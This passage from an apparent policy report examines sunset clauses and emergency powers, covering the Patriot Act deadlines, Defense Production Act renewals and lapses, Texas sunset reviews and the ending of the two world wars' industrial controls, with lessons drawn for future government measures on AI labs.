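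Members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies by February 2025, and only one became law. It ended the Covid-19 emergency on 10 April 2023, three years after the declaration and a month before the end date the Biden administration had already announced. Earlier attempts met opposition from the House majority, which controls the chamber's rules and can switch off the fast procedure that the Act uses to guarantee a vote. The majority voted to do this to a resolution that Representative Paul Gosar introduced in May 2021. Gosar introduced an identical one two days after that vote, and the majority then switched off the procedure for every resolution on the Covid-19 emergency. In March 2022 the Senate voted 48 to 47 to end the emergency, but the House did not take the matter up.

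The obvious fix is to make emergencies expire by default. The *Article One Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Republican Chip Roy, would end a national emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution approving it. The President would then need a majority in both houses to continue an emergency, rather than just over a third of one house to stop Congress from ending it. Senator Mike Lee introduced an earlier version during Trump's first term and has since reintroduced it, with support from both parties, but Congress has not passed it.

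### An ending imposed by a court

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the law behind most sanctions, does not let a president impose tariffs. Trump had used it to tax imports from most of the world. He ended the tariffs the same day, but in March he renewed the trade emergency that had been the basis for the broadest of them. In June a trade court judge pressed the government to pay refunds faster, according to Seth's *US trade court to Trump administration* (2026). By early August the government had refunded about $100 billion of the $166 billion it owed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration pays out milestone $100 billion in tariff refunds* (2026). The refunds go to the businesses that paid the duties, so customers who paid higher prices because of the tariffs may get nothing back.

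The importers could win because the 1977 law has limits that a judge could apply. Other emergency powers have almost none. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond 2026) notes that courts often treat an emergency declaration as a political question, and that nearly 100 statutory provisions require only a declaration. One of them waives limits on investments under the DPA, and Trump made that waiver available by declaring an energy emergency. Diamond wants judges to examine such cases more closely. It would be more reliable for Congress to write emergency powers with conditions that a court can check, such as a named threat or a list of the firms covered.

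### The Patriot Act's ten deadlines

The President can continue an emergency under the 1976 Act without a vote of Congress. The surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of October 2001 needed such a vote to continue, which makes them a better test of an ordinary sunset clause. Sixteen provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. The clause produced ten deadlines over the next 14 years.

| Deadline | What Congress did |
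|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Extended all 16 provisions by five weeks |
| 3 February 2006 | Extended them again, to 10 March |
| 10 March 2006 | Made 14 permanent and gave the other two until the end of 2009 |
| 31 December 2009 | Extended by two months |
| 28 February 2010 | Extended by a year |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended by three months |
| 27 May 2011 | Extended by four years |
| 1 June 2015 | Let the powers lapse briefly, then narrowed and extended them to December 2019 |
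| 15 December 2019 | Extended by three months |
| 15 March 2020 | Did not renew |

Of the two provisions that stayed temporary, one covered court orders for business records and the other covered "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another. In 2004 Congress added a third power, to watch a suspected foreign terrorist with no known link to a group, and from 2006 all three had the same deadlines. They lapsed in 2020.

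Fourteen of the 16 provisions became permanent less than four and a half years after they were enacted as temporary measures. For those 14, the sunset clause led to one serious review. The other two remained in force past nine deadlines and expired at the tenth. Congress attached at least two of the extensions to spending bills, so members who opposed the surveillance could vote against it only by voting against funding the government.

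The 2015 deadline did change policy. Two years earlier, the contractor Edward Snowden had revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business records provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Opponents did not have the votes to repeal the provision, but they used the government's need for a renewal to get a ban on bulk collection. A sunset clause can help critics most when new information arrives shortly before the deadline.

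The final lapse was close to an accident, because large majorities in both chambers had voted to keep the powers. In March 2020 the House voted 278 to 136 for a renewal with some changes, and in May the Senate voted 80 to 16 for its own version. Trump then threatened a veto, the House dropped the vote, and the two chambers never agreed on a text. Even after the lapse, a savings clause kept the powers available for investigations that had already begun and for offences already committed.

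Economic controls may be easier to end than surveillance powers. The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 let the President control wages and prices, and it expired automatically in 1974. By then both business groups and trade unions had turned against the controls. Tullock's theory would predict this difference, because the controls had given few people anything they could sell, while the agencies that used the surveillance powers wanted to keep them.

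### Sunset reviews in the states

American states have tried a more thorough method, setting expiry dates for government agencies and requiring a review before each one. Colorado passed such a law in 1976, and about 35 states had one by the early 1980s. The reviews took up a lot of legislators' time, and around a third of those states later repealed or suspended their laws. Comparing states does not clearly show what the reviews achieved, because the states that kept them may have been the most willing to cut agencies anyway.

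Texas has kept one of the strictest sunset systems. Most of its agencies face abolition every 12 years unless the legislature renews them, and a commission with its own staff studies each agency first. Since the late 1970s, the state has abolished about 40 agencies outright and moved the work of about 50 others elsewhere. Many of these were small boards, and most agencies that come up for review survive with changes. Still, Texas has a better record of ending agencies than Congress has of ending national emergencies. A likely reason is that Texas legislators receive a report before they vote, written by staff who do not work for the agency under review.

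Deadlines in Texas also give legislators something to bargain with. In 2017 the lieutenant governor held back a routine bill to keep the state's medical board from expiring, to force action on unrelated legislation, and the governor had to call a special session to save the board. Legislators could hold up the renewal of an AI measure that the country needed in the same way, especially if it were the only measure expiring and everyone knew the date.

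Texas law also normally lets an abolished agency keep its powers for up to a year so that it can finish its business. An office that had supervised an AI lab would need a similar period.

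## The Defense Production Act as a temporary law

Congress gave the Defense Production Act an end date from the start. The Act is the longest-running American test of a sunset clause on industrial powers. Several of the President's strongest powers over the economy expired within three years. The rest of the Act is still in force 76 years after it passed, and presidents have used it for purposes far from war, such as getting baby formula to shops.

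### The powers that ended in 1953

Congress modelled the Act on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which had given President Roosevelt sweeping authority over the economy, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The 1950 Act gave President Truman the powers that survive as Titles I and III, and also let him ration consumer goods and control prices and wages.

The price and wage controls affected businesses and workers across the country, so opposition was widespread. President Eisenhower began lifting them within weeks of taking office in January 1953, and Congress let the authority behind them expire, along with the powers over property, labour disputes and credit. State control of plants had also become contentious. In April 1952 President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, claiming a power outside the Act, and two months later the Supreme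 Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them.

The powers that lasted have hidden costs of the kind Higgs described. Few customers who wait behind a defence order know why, while the contractor who gets a Title III grant and the officer who gets equipment on time notice the benefit. Officials also use the priority power constantly. Haynes Boone cites a count by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or nearly 1,000 a day. According to the U.S. Army War College's *Defense Production Act 1950-2020*, Congress limited the President's ability to manage the economy broadly but kept the authority to direct funding and support.

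A simpler explanation is that the fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953, which weakened the case for wartime price controls, while the Cold War continued and the armed forces still needed weapons on time. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from a single law. If the first explanation is right, though, a measure that guarantees one AI lab steady government work will be harder to end than a rule that burdens every lab equally.

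### A widening idea of defence

The Act applies to "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly broadened. It now covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and aid to foreign militaries. Congress added preparedness for natural disasters and other emergencies in 1994, and protecting and restoring critical infrastructure in 2003. The Congressional Research Service notes that a Senate bill would add housing.

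The definition is so wide that presidents of both parties can pursue their own goals without amending the law. Biden used Title III for clean energy, over the objections of some members of Congress. Trump has used it for minerals and natural gas, and in October 2026 he determined that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defence (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). The same month, the administration announced up to $150 million of Title III money for refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

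The sums have grown too. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion in a single pandemic law. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

A wider purpose makes a law harder to end. Congress could have let a law about the Korean War expire at the armistice, but no comparable event will end the need for "energy production" or "critical infrastructure". Each added purpose also gives another industry a reason to support renewal. A statute on frontier models could widen in the same way, from one named danger to the general strength of the national AI industry, unless its drafters tie it to that danger.

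### Fifty-three renewals and counting

The Congressional Research Service counted 53 renewals of the Act, or about one every 17 months. The illustrative renewal odds used earlier would predict a shorter run. If each renewal had an independent 0.9 chance of passing, the chance of 53 in a row would be about 0.4 percent. At 0.95, it would still be only 7 percent. This calculation can't give a precise estimate of the odds, because the votes were not really independent and anyone choosing a law to study is likely to pick one that survived. But it does suggest that supporters of the Act could usually count on a renewal.

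The intervals have varied a great deal, and the latest ones are the shortest.

| Renewal | New expiry date | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 30 September 2019 | Five years |
| August 2018, in the annual defence bill | 30 September 2025 | Six years |
| 12 November 2025, in a spending law, after a lapse | 30 January 2026 | Four months |
| December 2025, in the annual defence bill | 30 September 2026 | Eight months |
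| 2 September 2026, in a stopgap spending law | 11 December 2026 | Ten weeks |

Short extensions in principle give Congress more chances to change the Act. They can leave members time to work out amendments, though long extensions take up less of their time, according to the Congressional Research Service. But none of the last four renewals was a separate bill about the Act. The latest is a single sentence in a law that began as a bill on duty-free imports from Africa, and the Congressional Record (2026) prints it between an extension for food aid and one for fees on toxic chemicals. The Senate passed the whole package by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, GovCon Wire reports. A member who wanted narrower powers could object only by voting against funding the government, as with the Patriot Act.

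Renewals have also produced reforms that presidents ignored. In 2009 Congress created the Defense Production Act Committee to coordinate agencies' use of the Act, and told the President to appoint an executive director. No president ever appointed one, and in 2014 Congress dropped the requirement and cut back what the committee had to report on.

### What happened when the Act lapsed

Congress has let the Act lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. The longer lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991. It began two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, so the United States fought the whole Gulf War without the Act.

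The government placed priority orders anyway. In January 1991, just over a week before the air war began, President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12742, which relied on older laws that had no end date. One of them was the Selective Service Act of 1948, the military draft law. It lets the President place orders for the armed forces that firms must fill first, and take over the plants of firms that refuse. The lapse therefore did not stop priority orders, and it left the government relying on a law with a seizure power that Congress had let expire from the DPA in 1953. An AI statute with a strict end date could have the same weakness if officials can turn to an older, harsher law when the statute expires.

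The second lapse began when the Act expired on 30 September 2025 and lasted until 12 November, during a government shutdown. According to Haynes Boone's advice to contractors, agencies could not sign new rated contracts or add a priority rating to an unrated contract, but the savings clause still required contractors to carry out the rated contracts they already held.

That savings clause was meant to protect suppliers, but it may also let agencies place new rated orders after the Act lapses. Many government contracts are frameworks that fix the terms in advance and let an agency place orders as needs arise. Haynes Boone thinks agencies could arguably still place new rated orders under a framework that had a rating before the lapse, because doing so counts as carrying out an existing contract. If the Defense Department had signed a five-year rated framework with an AI lab in September 2025,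 officials could, on that reading, have kept sending the lab new rated orders until 2030, even if Congress had never renewed the Act. A drafter could avoid this by protecting only orders that officials placed before the expiry date.

The clause also gives officials a reason to sign contracts quickly as a deadline approaches, since anything they sign in time will survive it.

It is unclear how much disruption the 2025 lapse caused. At the average rate of recent years, agencies would have issued around 42,000 rated contracts and orders in those 43 days. Some of these could continue under existing frameworks, and the shutdown would have slowed contracting anyway. Firms also had good reason to expect the powers to return. Haynes Boone told its clients during the lapse that renewal was likely, and a contractor who expects renewal will not reorganise its order book for a gap of a few weeks.

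### The parts that never expire

Four sections of the Act have no end date. Under one of them, the Act cannot be used to impose wage or price controls unless Congress first passes a joint resolution allowing them. Congress made this ban permanent while leaving most of the Act's powers temporary, which is a useful model for an AI law. For example, a limit on what officials may do with a lab's information should remain in force after their power to demand that information expires.

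Another permanent section protects firms from liability. A manufacturer that delays a commercial customer's order to fill a rated one has a defence if the customer sues. This defence has to outlast the Act because lawsuits often come years after the delay.

Four sections of the Defense Production Act are permanent, including those on reviewing foreign investments in American companies and on voluntary agreements. The power to demand information from businesses, which Biden's reporting rule for AI developers relied on, is not in any of the four, so it lapses with the rest of the act.

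### The Act's status in December 2026

The Act is in force until 11 December 2026, rather than expiring on 30 September. Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

*December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that by 30 November, Congress had not agreed on funding after that date. The administration had reportedly suggested another stopgap until 31 March, while some Democrats preferred one ending in February. A new stopgap will extend the DPA only if it includes a clause to do so. Without that clause, agencies will be unable to sign new rated contracts, as in October 2025, but can still enforce existing ones.

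### How voluntary agreements work

Competitors who agree on prices, output or who serves which customer normally break antitrust law. In an emergency, a government may want them to coordinate in some of these ways, for example so that manufacturers do not all send masks to the same city. A voluntary agreement legally protects them when they do.

The President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the President, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or to preparedness for it. The official then needs the Attorney General's approval just to consult the firms about an agreement, and the Attorney General must first consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces antitrust law. The sponsoring agency must have rules for meetings with the firms. It must announce each meeting in advance, have a government official run it, and keep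 a full transcript.

Two officials must approve the text that the firms and the agency work out. The sponsor must certify that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that the same purpose could not reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition or without any agreement. An agreement lasts up to five years, and extending it takes a new certification and finding. The government can also end it early.

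The legal protection is a defence, which is narrower than an exemption. A rival or a prosecutor can still bring a case, and the firm must then prove that it acted within the agreement and followed the rules. The defence fails if the firm's purpose was to violate antitrust law. It covers only what the firm did while the agreement was in force.

During the pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used this power to let makers and distributors of medical supplies share information. A similar agreement could let AI labs share evidence of attacks on their systems or of dangerous abilities in their models without merging anything.

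The Act's provision for agreements between rival companies is better designed to be temporary than most of the Act. The Attorney General, who must approve each extension, does not run the programme and is responsible for protecting competition. But the section that authorizes these agreements is permanent, so an administration could keep replacing one agreement with another without a vote in Congress. And when an agreement ends, each lab still has the information its rivals shared. The subject of an agreement therefore matters more than its end date, because an agreement on security flaws creates less of this problem than one on training methods.

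### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

The U.S. House's *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) would replace these short extensions with a long one and add several new limits to the Act. The House Financial Services Committee sent it to the full House on 15 April, according to Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation. It had no companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August, and it will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

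Title I now lets the President use the priority power whenever it is "necessary or appropriate" for national defence. The bill would delete "or appropriate" and add a condition that the President act to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This condition would go into a subsection that limits when Title I can be used to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". That placement suggests a narrower limit than the Congressional Research Service describes, since it treats the condition as applying to all of Title I. An order to ration advanced chips among all buyers would fall under the condition, but an order to one lab to serve the Defense Department first might not.

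Even where the condition applies, it is easy to meet, because a president who wanted to control the chip market could declare an emergency the same day.

Control of a civilian market could last no more than a year. The President could extend it by up to 180 days, for a maximum of about 18 months, by personally reporting to Congress that the extension was essential. The extension does not need a vote. The clause also does not prohibit ending a control and starting a new one on the same material. Ackerman's plan for emergencies included such a prohibition to keep restarts from getting around the time limit.

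Subsidies would have the same one-year limit, with renewals of up to 180 days. For each renewal, the President would have to certify that the subsidy was the most efficient way to meet its purpose and explain why the market could not do so. Current law does not limit how long subsidies can last. The new limit would not cover loans or promises to buy, so an agency that wanted to support a firm for longer could use those instead.

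The Act currently requires a presidential determination before most Title III purchases and an act of Congress for the larger ones. Presidents have regularly waived these requirements, as Biden did in 2023 and Trump did in a series of energy decisions in April 2026. The bill would remove both the waiver and the need for an act of Congress, and would raise the threshold for notifying committees from $50 million to $100 million. Congress would have a weaker check, but one that presidents could not waive. That may be a reasonable exchange, since presidents have waived the current requirements so often.

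The bill would let the government buy shares in a company, as the Pentagon did with MP Materials, as long as all federal holdings combined stayed below 15 percent of the company. If the government already owned 10 percent of a lab through another programme, it could use the Act to buy almost 5 percent more.

Another condition could matter more for AI. Before any purchase, the manager of the Act's fund would have to report that the company could not raise more equity from private investors on commercially reasonable terms. The government therefore could not use the Act to buy a stake in a leading lab that investors are eager to fund, though it might be able to buy one in a struggling chip supplier.

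A government can also gain influence through contract terms, such as a veto over the sale of a factory. The bill would not limit such terms, but it would require officials to send Congress the documents, including those setting out any governance rights, within ten days.

Officials would have to sell shares "as soon as commercially feasible", but they should also match the timing of similar investors and consider national security. Either qualification could justify waiting for years. The official responsible for selling would also come from the committee that makes the investments, and might not want to admit that one had failed. An annual report would have to give the reason for each holding and its gain or loss, so Congress would at least know what to ask about. The Senate Armed Services Committee has taken up the same problem in its defence bill, with limits on direct purchases of shares,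 an oversight board and required briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

Parts of the bill would expand the Act. It would add public health emergencies to the definition of national defence. The President could waive "relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies or permitting for the infrastructure needed to make them, though the Congressional Research Service points out that the bill does not define which regulations are relevant. The fund's annual carryover limit would rise from $750 million to $2 billion.

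The bill would move the Act's end date to 30 September 2031. Until then, the one-year limits would matter more than the sunset clause because they apply to each control and subsidy separately. The bill's most useful idea for AI measures is that Congress can leave a power available for years and still make each use of it short. But of the bill's main limits, only those on market controls and subsidies work this way. An ordinary rated order would still last as long as its contract.

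### The argument over standing powers

Supporters want the powers ready before a crisis, because an agency that has to learn them during one will use them badly. The pandemic gives them some evidence, since FEMA acknowledged that it may not have had enough trained staff to manage the Act, which may have confused other agencies. In the Hudson Institute report *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, Schadlow finds that the Pentagon's offices are often understaffed and lack the expertise to judge many projects. Joel Dodge, whose work is listed in Vanderbilt University's *Civilian Mobilization Under the Defense Production Act*, would turn the neglected committee into a real planning body. He has also proposed using the Act to acquire chips for a public cloud computing service, so some supporters see its purpose very broadly.

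Ten-week extensions also make the government a poor commercial partner, because a mine or a chip plant takes years to build. Investors who doubt that the programme will last will either stay away or charge more.

Critics answer that the Act's flexibility has become the problem. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (Cato Institute, 2026) calls the Act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that both parties use to subsidise favoured industries. The R Street Institute's *Stop Misusing and Abusing the Defense Production Act* accepts that the Act has practical uses in disasters but collects essays against extending it to other goals, such as Biden's energy policy. The critics have the stronger argument on the sunset clause, because it has not prevented the uses they object to, several of which came soon after a renewal.

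Supporters and critics disagree less than they appear to, because most of the supporters' evidence is about staff and planning, while most of the critics' complaints are about orders and money. Cecire (2025) finds that agencies have used the Act inconsistently, and suggests a more permanent organisation to run it and a clearer line between emergency and routine use. For AI, that could mean a small permanent office that understands frontier models and has plans ready, but cannot give orders until Congress grants that power or a declared emergency triggers it, in either case for a fixed period. The risk, as Higgs described it, is that officials who spend their careers preparing to use a power tend to find reasons to use it, so the office that drafts the orders should not be the one that recommends renewing them.

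## Wartime controls on private industry and how they ended

Presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act one contract at a time. In the two world wars, the American and British governments directed whole industries, while private owners kept their shares and usually their managers. These controls ended at very different speeds. Times in the last column are counted from the armistice of November 1918 for the First World War and from Japan's surrender in September 1945 for the Second.

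| Measure | Ending provided by law | Actual end | Time after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Industries Board (US) | President's decision | 1 January 1919 | 7 weeks |
| Telephones and telegraphs (US) | Proclamation of a peace treaty | 31 July 1919 | 9 months |
| Railroads (US) | 21 months after that proclamation | 1 March 1920 | 16 months |
| War Production Board (US) | President's decision | 3 November 1945 | 2 months |
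| Most price controls (US) | 30 June 1946, later 30 June 1947 | November 1946 | 14 months |
| Identity cards (UK) | Order declaring the emergency over | February 1952 | 6½ years |
| Federal rent control, most areas (US) | Fixed dates, often renewed | July 1953 | Nearly 8 years |
| Food rationing (UK) | Fixed dates, often renewed | July 1954 | Nearly 9 years |

### The railroads

In November 1917, seven months after the United States entered the First World War, its railroads were short of 148,000 freight cars. On 26 December President Wilson announced a federal takeover of the railroads under a 1916 army funding law that let the president seize transport systems in wartime. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo became Director General of Railroads. He pooled the equipment of rival companies and reassigned 850,000 freight cars, and a year later the shortage had become a small surplus, according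 to Financial History (2024).

The companies still belonged to their shareholders, and the Federal Control Act of March 1918 set what the government could pay them. Each railroad would receive up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. A railroad that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years would get $10 million a year. If it earned $13 million under government control, the Treasury kept the extra $3 million, and if it earned $6 million, the Treasury made up the other $4 million. A company that disputed its figure could go to a board of three referees and then to the Court of Claims. The formula was simple and relied on past earnings that nobody could now manipulate, but it gave the companies no reason to keep costs down.

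Congress also planned for the end of federal control. The government had to return each railroad "in substantially as good repair" as it had found it. Congress declared the Act to be emergency legislation that did not prejudge future policy. It limited control to the war and a reasonable time afterward, at most 21 months after the President proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of a peace treaty.

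That limit was weaker than it looks, because the Senate never ratified the Treaty of Versailles. The United States made a separate peace with Germany, which President Harding proclaimed in November 1921. If the limit had been counted from that proclamation, the government could have kept the railroads until August 1923, almost five years after the fighting stopped. National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* suggests that Congress had to change the terms of return because there was no treaty. But the Act also let the President return all the railroads whenever he thought it desirable, and Wilson eventually did.

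A month after the armistice, McAdoo asked Congress to extend control of the railroads to January 1924. Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* reproduces a newspaper article from January 1919 that gives his reasons. He had justified spending about $600 million on improvements in 1918 by the "necessity of war", and could no longer use that argument. He also thought twenty-one months was too short to plan and carry out improvements to the whole system, even if the companies agreed. Dixon (1922), in *Railroads and Government*, thinks the real purpose was to test unified operation in peacetime, so that the country could choose a permanent system based on evidence.

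Dixon, a Princeton economist, had some sympathy with this but thought the plan would have made it almost impossible to return the railroads to their owners. Freight cars were already scattered across the country, regardless of who owned them. Each railroad's debts to the government for new equipment were growing, and after five more years they would have been too large for the companies to take on. Nationalisation would then have been the obvious solution. An official may, like McAdoo, have good reasons to ask for an extension to finish the job, but the extension can also make it impossible to end the measure.

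The railroad unions wanted to go further. Under the Plumb Plan, named after their lawyer Glenn Plumb, the government would buy the railroads and lease them to a national corporation. The President, the workers and the operating officials would each choose five of its 15 directors. The corporation would split any surplus between the government and the employees, and a large surplus would lead to lower rates. The plan had almost no influence on Congress. Most of the other proposals kept private ownership and added regulation, and even the railroad executives asked for a rule guaranteeing adequate rates.

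For most of 1919, nobody knew what would happen to the railroads. Wilson had told Congress in December 1918 that he had no solution, and in May 1919 he announced from Paris that the owners would get their railroads back at the end of the year. The Railroad Administration stopped planning ahead and cut maintenance. For several months it also paid some of its debts in certificates, because Congress had not passed its funding. Dixon judges 1918 a success on the whole, but says 1919 did not satisfy the public, the railroads or the officials running them.

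### The terms of the railroads' return

On 24 December 1919 Wilson set the return of the railroads for 1 March 1920. Congress passed the *Transportation Act of 1920* about a week before that date, and Wilson signed it on 28 February. Much of the act dealt with the practical steps of ending federal control. It ended the government's power to run the railroads but kept a narrower power to settle accounts, with $200 million of new money and whatever remained in the old funds. Anyone with a claim against a railroad from the period of control had up to two years to sue a federal agent. The companies had to keep their records and open them to government inspectors until everything was settled. They could spread their debts for improvements over ten years at 6 percent interest.

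Congress also guaranteed each railroad's income for six months, at half of its annual wartime compensation, and barred anyone from reducing rates without permission from the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. A company had two weeks to accept the guarantee, and one that accepted had to give the Treasury most of what it earned above the guaranteed amount. Thirty-nine large railroads declined, preferring, as Dixon puts it, to "take a sporting chance". Letting companies choose probably raised the cost to the government, since those that expected to do well were the most likely to refuse.

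Dixon puts the operating loss from the 26 months of control at over $1.2 billion and the cost of the six-month guarantee at $668 million. The government therefore lost about $46 million a month while it ran the railroads and paid about $111 million a month under the guarantee when it returned them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a large pay award in the summer of 1920 took effect before the rate increases meant to cover it. But Dixon also blames the guarantee for weakening the companies' interest in controlling costs. A government that budgets only for the period of control may badly underestimate the cost of ending it.

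The promise to return the railroads in good repair also caused trouble, because nobody had inspected them or counted their supplies when the government took over. The companies wanted to compare the physical condition of the property before and after, while the government wanted to compare spending on maintenance, adjusted for prices. Officials expected claims of $700 million to $800 million. By July 1921 they had settled $226 million of these claims for $68 million, or about 30 cents on the dollar. Dixon thinks the tracks and freight cars were in worse condition, but the companies could not prove how much worse. An inventory in the first weeks would have cost little by comparison. An AI order could require a similar inventory of a lab's chips, staff and work in progress.

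Some effects of government operation outlasted it. The government held railroad debts that Dixon thought might reach $950 million, and the post of Director General still existed in 1926, when it passed to the Treasury Secretary. Government operation had also made much tighter regulation acceptable. The Commission had to set rates that would let the railroads in each region earn a fair return, initially 5.5 percent of the value of their property. It also gained powers over new shares and bonds, and a new board heard disputes over pay.

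The most unusual rule applied to railroads that earned more than a 6 percent return on their value. They had to put half of the excess into their own reserves and pay the other half into a federal fund that lent money to railroads. For example, a railroad worth $100 million that earned $8 million had to put $1 million into its reserve and pay $1 million into the fund. Congress repealed this rule in 1933.

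The 1920 Act also left the President's wartime power to seize railroads in force. Franklin Roosevelt used this residual power in a labour dispute in 1943, after it had gone unused for more than 20 years. President Truman used it again in 1950, and the Army was formally in charge of the railroads for the next 21 months, although their own managers ran them.

### Telephones and telegraphs

The government took over the telephone and telegraph companies at the end of July 1918 and returned them exactly a year later. The resolution authorising the takeover set a stricter limit than the railroad law, since control could not outlast the proclamation of a peace treaty. Congress ended control sooner by repealing the resolution. If it had waited for the proclamation, the government would have kept the companies until November 1921.

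Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who ran the telephone and telegraph networks, wanted the government to keep them. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) shows how he lost the support of nearly everyone else. He approved higher long-distance and local rates and a new telephone connection charge, which angered customers who had hoped for cheaper service under public control. State regulators had lost their power over local rates, a loss the Supreme Court upheld in June 1919. Unions found that the government resisted strikes at least as firmly as AT&T, the largest telephone company, had. Burleson also took control of the undersea telegraph cables a week after the armistice, which made it hard to believe that he was acting out of military need.

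The return was relatively easy because the companies had changed little. Burleson had told managers and staff to carry on as before and later put industry executives on the board that directed operations. The Treasury's final bill was about $13 million, roughly a hundredth of the loss on the railroads. Congress let the higher rates continue for up to four months after the return to give the companies time to apply for new ones. AT&T had wanted a connection charge for years, and it kept the one Burleson had introduced to save labour and materials during the war.

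Competition did not recover as well as the companies did. The government returned the wires to their owners on time, but some of those owners no longer had a competitor. Burleson, who believed that the country should have a single telephone system, had ordered companies to draw up plans for merging with local rivals where the public wanted it, and he approved 34 mergers. AT&T's market share had fallen below half by 1907 but was 80 percent by 1934. Janson and Yoo argue that the takeover contributed to this increase, which historians usually attribute to the economics of telephone networks or to weak antitrust enforcement. The 34 mergers cannot explain most of it, and a change in policy probably mattered more. In 1921 Congress let telephone companies merge with the Commission's approval, much as Burleson had recommended in 1919.

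Higgs, who uses wartime controls as evidence for his ratchet effect, expects people to become more tolerant of controls after living under them. The public instead became less tolerant after wartime control of the telephones. Proposals for public ownership continued during the 1920s but never won much support again.

### The War Industries Board

The War Industries Board, which the financier Bernard Baruch led from March 1918, decided which factories got scarce materials first. It could cut off a manufacturer that refused to cooperate, though Baruch usually had to bargain with large industries such as steel and cars. Baruch proposed closing the board eight days after the armistice. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Accept Baruch's Resignation from the War Board*, his reason was that cancelled war contracts had ended the shortages, and the board had already lifted its restrictions.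 In the letter *Woodrow Wilson to Bernard M. Baruch*, the President agreed that the board should close on 1 January 1919 and that permanent departments should take over any work the government still needed.

The War Industries Board's controls ended faster than any of the other large wartime controls, in large part because of how the board was set up. Beede's *War Industries Board* (2014) describes it as largely a creation of executive orders. The board owned no factories and had no guaranteed incomes to pay, and its chairman wanted to leave.

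The drawback of this speed was that the board took no part in moving industry back to civilian production, and the government had no other plan for doing so. Phenomenal World (2022) connects the sudden end of wartime controls to the sharp boom and bust that followed, and even to the Great Depression. The link to the boom and bust is plausible, although higher interest rates also contributed to the slump of 1920. The link to the Depression is hard to support, because the decision to end controls was made a decade earlier.

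Some businesses missed the arrangement. In early 1919 a new Industrial Board in the Commerce Department tried to negotiate lower prices with industry, officially to prevent a depression. Himmelberg (1968) argues in *Business, Antitrust Policy, and the Industrial Board of the Department of Commerce* that organised business groups were really trying to force a change in antitrust law. The board soon closed over antitrust concerns, but supporters of regulated competition still held up the wartime board as a model, as Kirat and Marty describe. In 1933 President Roosevelt set up the National Recovery Administration, which let industries write their own codes of competition, and chose Hugh Johnson, who had represented the Army on Baruch's board, to run it. Closing the wartime board quickly had not stopped its former staff from helping to revive its approach in the next crisis.

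### Production and prices after 1945

The War Production Board did the same job in the Second World War with stronger powers. It allocated steel, copper and aluminium, and stopped the production of civilian cars. The argument over how to end these controls began in the summer of 1944, a year before the war ended. The board's chairman, Donald Nelson, wanted firms that had finished their war work to start making civilian goods. Military leaders feared that this would slow the war effort, and large manufacturers still busy with war orders did not want smaller rivals to reach the civilian market first. Nelson lost, and Roosevelt sent him on a mission to China. The same problem would arise if the government released one AI lab from a security order while its competitors were still working under theirs.

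After Japan surrendered, the War Production Board lifted most of its restrictions within weeks, and it closed on 3 November 1945. A smaller agency, the Civilian Production Administration, took over controls on the few materials that were still scarce, mainly for housing. Officials could hand unfinished work to this agency, but its existence also meant that some controls continued into 1947.

Price controls ended much less smoothly. Congress had authorised them until 30 June 1946. Truman, the unions and many consumers wanted them to continue until supplies recovered, while manufacturers and farmers wanted them to end. Congress passed an extension, but with so many exceptions that Truman vetoed it on 29 June, and the controls lapsed the next day. On 25 July he signed a second bill that was only slightly stronger.

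Consumer prices rose about 7 percent in the three years to June 1946, then almost 6 percent in July alone. When officials reimposed price controls on meat, farmers kept their cattle off the market, and butchers ran out of meat just before the congressional elections. Truman lifted the controls on meat in October. The Republicans won both houses in November, and a few days later Truman removed nearly all remaining controls except those on rents, sugar and rice. By December, consumer prices were 15 percent higher than in June.

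Some of the inflation in these figures had already happened during the war, so it cannot all be attributed to ending controls too soon. Sellers had reduced quality, dropped discounts and traded on the black market, and the official index did not fully record any of this. A great deal of extra money was also available to spend. *World War II Inflation, September 1939-August 1948* reports that the stock of money nearly tripled over those nine years, while wholesale prices more than doubled. Controls could hold prices down for a while, but they did not remove the money that was pushing prices up. Hugh Rockoff's *Drastic Measures*, a history of American wage and price controls, therefore treats the controls' effect on inflation and their politics as separate questions.

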